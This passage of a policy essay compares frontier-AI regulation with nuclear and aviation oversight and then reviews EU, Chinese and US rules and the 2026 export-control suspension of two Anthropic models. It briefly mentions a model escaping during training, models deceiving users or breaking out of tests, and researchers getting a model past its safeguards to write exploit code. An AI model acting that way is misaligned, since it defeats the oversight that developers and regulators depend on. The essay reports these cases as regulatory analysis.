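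Experts' confidence in companies varies widely with where they work. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. The gap was smaller for government, in which 56% of university experts and 48% of private-sector experts lacked confidence. A panel of "independent experts" could therefore reach different conclusions about self-regulation depending on how many of its members came from industry.

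## State control of nuclear technology and aviation

Governments have controlled nuclear technology and aviation for decades, so these industries are better evidence than opinion polls of what state regulators can do. In the 1940s the US government owned almost all of the country's nuclear industry. In aviation, private companies design, build and fly aircraft but need a government licence at each step.

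### The American nuclear monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the bomb programme from the army in January 1947. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb had lobbied for civilian control. The act banned patents on nuclear weapons and treated information about bombs and reactors as secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if they did not work for the government. Anyone who passed on such secrets intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

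The AEC still depended on contractors for much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the sites and decided what they would make, but the contractors employed most of the experts.

This monopoly kept American companies from building their own reactors but had little effect abroad. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the wartime project, tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb before the act shut them out, tested its own in 1952. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to build and own reactors under licence, partly because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry without the government paying for all of it.

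### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946 the State Department asked a small group of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer influenced the group most. The others were David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and executives from General Electric, the chemical company Monsanto and a telephone company. Their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it.

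The consultants rejected the obvious solution of having countries promise not to make bombs and letting inspectors check. Power stations and bombs need the same materials and many of the same steps, so each country could legally get most of the way to a bomb and would suspect its rivals of doing so. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would want a job that was only policing.

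The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. The authority would do its own research, which would attract good scientists and keep its knowledge up to date. Countries could run less dangerous facilities under licence. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, everyone would know at once, and other countries would have time to respond.

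The experts also made a technical mistake. They hoped to "denature" fissile material by mixing in other isotopes, so that it would work in a reactor but not easily in a bomb. But in 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the Baruch Plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support the plan went no further.

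Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's changes had made agreement less likely. Stalin probably would not have accepted the original plan either, since he already had a bomb project and the plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners. Although the consultants knew how to make cheating detectable, they had no way to make rival governments want the agreement.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

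The 1954 law gave the AEC the conflicting jobs of encouraging companies to build nuclear plants and deciding whether those plants were safe. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the AEC estimated that the worst possible accident might kill 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the estimate, which became public only in 1973. In 1971 a federal court found that the AEC had made a "mockery" of the law that required it to consider environmental damage. The next year, at hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor after a pipe breaks, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence for the agency's safety rules.

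In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. Congress wanted to remove the conflict of interest between regulating and promoting nuclear power. After the 1973 oil embargo, it also wanted one agency to lead research on all kinds of energy.

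Many of the NRC's staff came from the AEC, so the split did not change the regulator's habits at once. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. A parliamentary inquiry called the disaster "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Separating regulation from promotion therefore seems necessary, though it does not guarantee a strict regulator.

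AI raises the same problem. CAISI, which would test models under OpenAI's plan, belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose main purpose is to help American business. In July 2026 OpenAI was also in early talks to give the US government 5% of the company, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (InternetUA, 2026). A government that owned shares in a developer would lose money whenever its own regulator blocked one of the developer's models.

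### How international nuclear inspections work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority the consultants imagined. It owns no mines or power plants. It helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert material to weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now carries out most of its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and which nearly every country has joined. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they gained the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

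Checking a country takes several steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility that holds it.
2. Facilities keep accounts of what comes in and goes out, as a bank does with cash.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to watch it between visits.
4. If the figures do not match, or the government refuses access, the IAEA's staff report to its board of 35 countries.
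5. The board can find the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounts depend on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 108 kg, 2 kg are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. This accounting is less reliable at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

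Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. They regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material during the 1980s while the country ran a large secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test dust for traces of uranium and plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 countries have joined it.

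The IAEA can detect and report violations, but what happens next depends on powerful states, five of which can veto any action by the Security Council. In 1992 inspectors' samples from North Korea contradicted what its government had declared about its plutonium, and the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council the next year. After a deal with the United States collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the treaty. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day and the United States soon followed, after which Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

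The system has still done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections explain only part of this. Bombs are also expensive, and American allies such as Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons.

### Altman's proposal for an AI agency

OpenAI's leaders first suggested an AI version of the IAEA in 2023. This international authority would have the power to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). At a summit in February 2026, Altman said that the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could act rapidly (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). In May, OpenAI backed a body led by the United States with China as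 a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). Altman then raised it with heads of government at the G7 meeting in June (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026).

Altman set out the plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. The forum would bring together governments, independent technical experts and others. According to SiliconANGLE, it would agree on standards, publish impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. Altman also wanted it to restrain the commercial pressure that leads companies to race unsafely.

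The forum's main tool would be certification. According to InternetUA, governments would join by accepting common rules, and companies on their territory would undergo regular checks. Axios reports that the forum would use access to frontier models and markets to make members comply. Under the NPT, countries similarly accept inspections in return for useful technology.

In September Altman took a similar message to the UN Security Council, at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He called for rapid reporting of incidents and for common ways to test models and assess their risks that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He also said that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

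The plan leaves open who would punish a country or company that broke the rules. Brookings suggests financial regulation as a model for enforcement. The G7 set up a task force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which can damage their access to finance. International experts also agree on how much capital banks should hold, and national regulators then enforce the rule. An AI forum could work the same way, with experts writing the standards and each member's regulator enforcing them. Members would need such a regulator, and the United States does not yet have one.

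American leadership is another difficulty. The IAEA has about 180 member countries and has kept operating despite many disputes between them. China wants to build its own institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It also has its own AI developers, so the promise of American models would be a weaker incentive for China than for a country without any.

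### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Fissile material is scarce, hard to make and impossible to duplicate. If someone steals 5 kg of plutonium, the owner has 5 kg less, so the IAEA's accounts can reveal the theft. An inspector cannot tell whether a thief has copied an AI model by checking that the original is still in place, because copying leaves it unchanged.

Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, it would take

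(2 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8) ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. If a developer publishes the weights, there is nothing left for inspectors to guard.

The chips that companies use to train models are a better match for nuclear technology. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that they are easier to control than nuclear supplies in one respect. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Training a frontier model also takes a huge, visible data centre. The 2024 paper cites a forecast that the largest training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

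Belfield would have governments track the chips used to make AI models instead of the models themselves. Governments would give each advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it. Auditors would visit data centres to check that nobody had moved the chips or tampered with them. They could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be running a secret training run, so the auditors could look for such runs without seeing what the chips were calculating. Only countries whose regulation met the international agency's standards could import the best chips.

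Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would weaken if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips or to spread the work over many small sites. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 10<sup>24</sup> in four. Controls on large data centres would then delay the spread of that model by a few years but not prevent it. The delay can still be useful if people use the time to build defences.

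The NPT also leaves the weapons programmes of its five nuclear powers outside the IAEA's inspections. An AI agency would have to inspect two of those powers, the United States and China, because the most capable models come from them. Arms-control treaties are a closer precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build one. But an inspector with full access to a frontier model could steal it.

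### What the United States and China agreed

No agency could govern frontier AI worldwide without the cooperation of the United States and China. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but China's state news agency called it artificial intelligence in its announcement (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

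Neither government explained what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would have a channel for warning Beijing but no stated duty to use it. Analysts told the press that the new working groups might still keep disputes from escalating (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Cold War offers some support for this view, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later negotiated the NPT and limits on their own weapons.

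Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi said that AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

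AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described this agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" military operations at another. A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement also goes only somewhat beyond what China had already accepted, since Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

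By early December the United States and China had announced no common tests, limits on training, inspections or penalties. They had also moved further from a bargain over chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it wants to make its own. An offer of chips in return for inspections would be worth less to China as its own chip industry improves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

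### How regulators certify an aircraft

Aviation shows what state control looks like when it has become routine. Before a manufacturer in the United States can sell a new type of airliner, it needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which confirms that the design meets safety rules. The process has several stages:

- The manufacturer applies, and the FAA decides which rules apply. If the design has an unusual feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
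- The two sides agree on a plan for proving that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight.
- The manufacturer carries out the tests and submits the results. FAA staff, or company employees acting for the FAA, check them.
- FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate.

The manufacturer then needs separate approval for its factory, and each aircraft it builds needs its own certificate. Airlines, pilots and mechanics need licences too. If a danger appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

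The rules link how likely a failure may be to how much harm it could do.

| Effect of a failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Nobody can prove the last figure by flight testing. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and an accident requires two such sensors to fail independently in the same hour, the chance is 10<sup>−5</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup> = 10<sup>−10</sup>, which is below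 the one-in-a-billion limit. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

Countries share the work of regulating aviation under the Chicago Convention of 1944. The country where a manufacturer is based normally certifies its aircraft, and other countries check and accept the result. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets minimum standards and audits governments but cannot fine them. Enforcement comes from restricting access to large markets. The European Union bans unsafe foreign airlines from its airspace, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose regulators don't meet the standards. Altman's plan to use market access as leverage is therefore closer to aviation regulation than to the IAEA.

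### Learning from accidents and mistakes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airliner crashes in the United States. Congress made the board fully independent in the mid-1970s, at about the time it split the AEC, because an accident can reveal mistakes by the FAA as well as by an airline. The board works out the cause with help from the manufacturer and the airline, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or punish anyone. Lawyers cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

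Regulators also want to hear about mistakes that did not cause an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

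The FAA responded with a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others report their errors. Many pilots would not have trusted their regulator with these reports, so NASA runs the system and removes names. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although crimes and accidents do not qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports. Staff at AI developers have no similar neutral body to which they can report near misses.

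Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack in 1968–77, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–22. The risk halved about every nine years. Regulation is only part of the reason, because engines, radar and flight simulators also improved. But the FAA and other regulators made many of these improvements compulsory, often after investigators had shown that they would have prevented a crash.

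### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its 737, a design from the 1960s, with larger and more efficient engines to compete quickly with a new Airbus model. The engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose down.

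Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Around the same time, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at low speed and move the tail four times as far. It would also act again if the pilots corrected it. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know about these changes.

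MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The rating made it acceptable to depend on a single sensor. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

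Boeing's own employees did much of the checking, under a system of delegated certification. The FAA has long authorised private individuals to make some safety findings on its behalf, and since 2009 it had let Boeing choose and manage the employees who did so. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit. In a survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had seen signs of undue pressure.

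The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to a similar failure but did not name MCAS. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the 45-year life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

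On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. After another false reading, the pilots switched off power to the tail's motor, as the procedure required, but at that speed they could not turn the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS forced the nose down again. China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA did so only on 13 March. It let the aircraft return in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

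Indonesia's investigators blamed Boeing's design, weak certification, poor maintenance and the crew's response. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it, partly because information about it was scattered among many documents. In 2020 the US House transport committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

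Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Most of the money went to airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only employee prosecutors charged.

Congress changed the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without pilot input. The FAA approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees can face penalties. The agency must also examine new and critical features itself before delegating decisions about them.

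### What the 737 MAX says about state regulation

An opponent of state regulation can point out that the FAA approved a dangerous aircraft and kept it flying after a crash had exposed the fault. But Boeing cut corners despite having strong private reasons to prevent the accidents, which cost it about $20 billion, not counting lost orders. Only governments could ground the whole fleet. Other countries acted before the FAA did, which is an argument for having several regulators, so that others can act when one makes a mistake.

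The case against delegation is stronger. Boeing's employees assessed a system on which their employer's sales depended, and what they knew did not always reach the FAA. But the FAA delegated much of its work during the decades in which flying became safer, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. FAA officials also made a bad decision themselves when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA's specific mistake in delegating was to hand over checks on a new feature before it understood what that feature could do.

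Lack of money contributed to the FAA's weak oversight. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The 45 FAA staff overseeing Boeing could not follow the work of 1,500 Boeing employees in any detail. More staff would have had a better chance of noticing that MCAS had changed, but they would not have solved the whole problem. The FAA's analysts did their job well when they predicted 15 more crashes, and the agency still left the aircraft in service.

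The 2020 law did not end Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight over Oregon because workers had not put back four bolts, though nobody died. The NTSB blamed Boeing's supervision of its factory and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated faults there. This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day and limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month. No industry body could have imposed that limit.

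An AI regulator would probably need to delegate more than the FAA does, because the developers employ so many of the people who understand frontier models. Aviation engineers can calculate the risk of a failure from an aircraft's parts, but no one can yet calculate from a model's weights how often it will deceive its users or break out of a test. The FAA took five years to certify the MAX, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

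Neither CAISI nor Anthropic's independent evaluators would work for the developer, so both proposals for testing AI avoid the worst feature of the Boeing arrangement. The White House accord is closer to that arrangement, because each company hires its own auditor. Whoever does the testing, the regulator needs enough experts of its own to notice when a company quadruples the power of a system it has already described as harmless, as Boeing did.

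## What states have done about frontier AI

The European Union, China and several American states have made binding rules for frontier AI, and in 2026 the US government twice restricted access to particular models. No government yet regulates frontier AI as closely as the FAA regulates aircraft. Critics of state regulation expect governments to be slow, lack expertise, act arbitrarily and have no power beyond their borders, and there is now enough evidence to check each of these claims.

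### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act puts some duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The company must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also:

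- test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would
- assess and reduce the large-scale risks it creates
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission
- protect the model against theft and other security failures.

Developers can follow an official code of practice to show that they comply.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It proposed no delay for general-purpose models.

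The charge that states are slow fits the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published the first draft in April 2021 and gained the power to fine frontier developers only in August 2026. Enforcement may also be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission fined X in December 2025, two years after opening a formal investigation.

### China's registration system

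China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Government agencies issued them without needing a vote in the legislature.

In China, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this means the company needs approval before release. To prepare, companies follow a 2024 technical document that lists 31 risks. They write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample from a separate list of questions it should not answer. By March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

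Chinese officials enforce these rules. The regulator said that in the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content. Its targets included unregistered services and apps that produced fake nude pictures of real people.

China's system mainly controls what chatbots tell the public. The first risk it lists is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Its rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover an escape during training like OpenAI's. A safety framework that Chinese officials published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with making weapons, but it is not binding. China has the strongest routine power to keep a model off the market, but uses it largely for a purpose that supporters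 of democratic regulation would reject.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 covers developers of models that take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and puts the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary, which the public may never see, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

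California's SB 53 legally requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which companies used to write voluntarily. Each developer still decides how much its framework promises. It can also rewrite the framework, provided that it publishes any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

An early dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for a model with such strong hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, would not comment on any investigation.

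New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and it is creating an office to oversee developers. Illinois legislators passed a similar law, SB 315, in spring 2026.

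| | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | August 2023 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Before release | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Pass an assessment and register | Publish a report on the model | Publish a report on the model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Prompt report of illegal content | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
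| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion can be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but in California the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of its revenue. A fine that small will not change a decision about a profitable model, although bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

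*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws in September. SB 813 sets up a way to certify independent evaluators of AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Florida went further and sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

The state laws weaken the claim that legislation is always too slow for AI. California's took effect about a year after it was introduced. But it passed quickly partly because it required little that the largest developers were not already doing.

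### The executive order of 2 June

The federal government had no comparable law. A selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated in August, listed only one AI bill that Congress had enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Officials had been arguing for weeks about how strict and compulsory the programme should be.

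The version Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on the president's general powers and creates no duties for companies. It gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

- Develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
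- Design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would also help to choose the partners.

Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials have treated the clause as a ban on licensing, but it means only that this part of the order does not create such a power. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to require a licence.

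### How the government shut down two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to defend their software. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

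At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out conflicting accounts of the danger from officials and Anthropic. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that revealed minor flaws, most of them easy to find. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that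 officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that if governments recalled models for flaws this small, developers could hardly release any new ones.

Anthropic later tested its claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that the example in Amazon's report was not unusually dangerous, though Anthropic had an interest in the result. The test does not rule out more dangerous uses of the same technique.

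The order's legal basis was also shaky. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

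Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems with the letter. First, the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered nearly every foreigner. Second, export law restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

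Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. But someone can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, found the government's authority plausible for model weights but doubtful for ordinary use. He points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered it. A customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving a court little reason to settle the question.

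The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

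Under conditions set by the Commerce Department, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these models and future ones. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government thus gained influence over Anthropic's future models without a new law.

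### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

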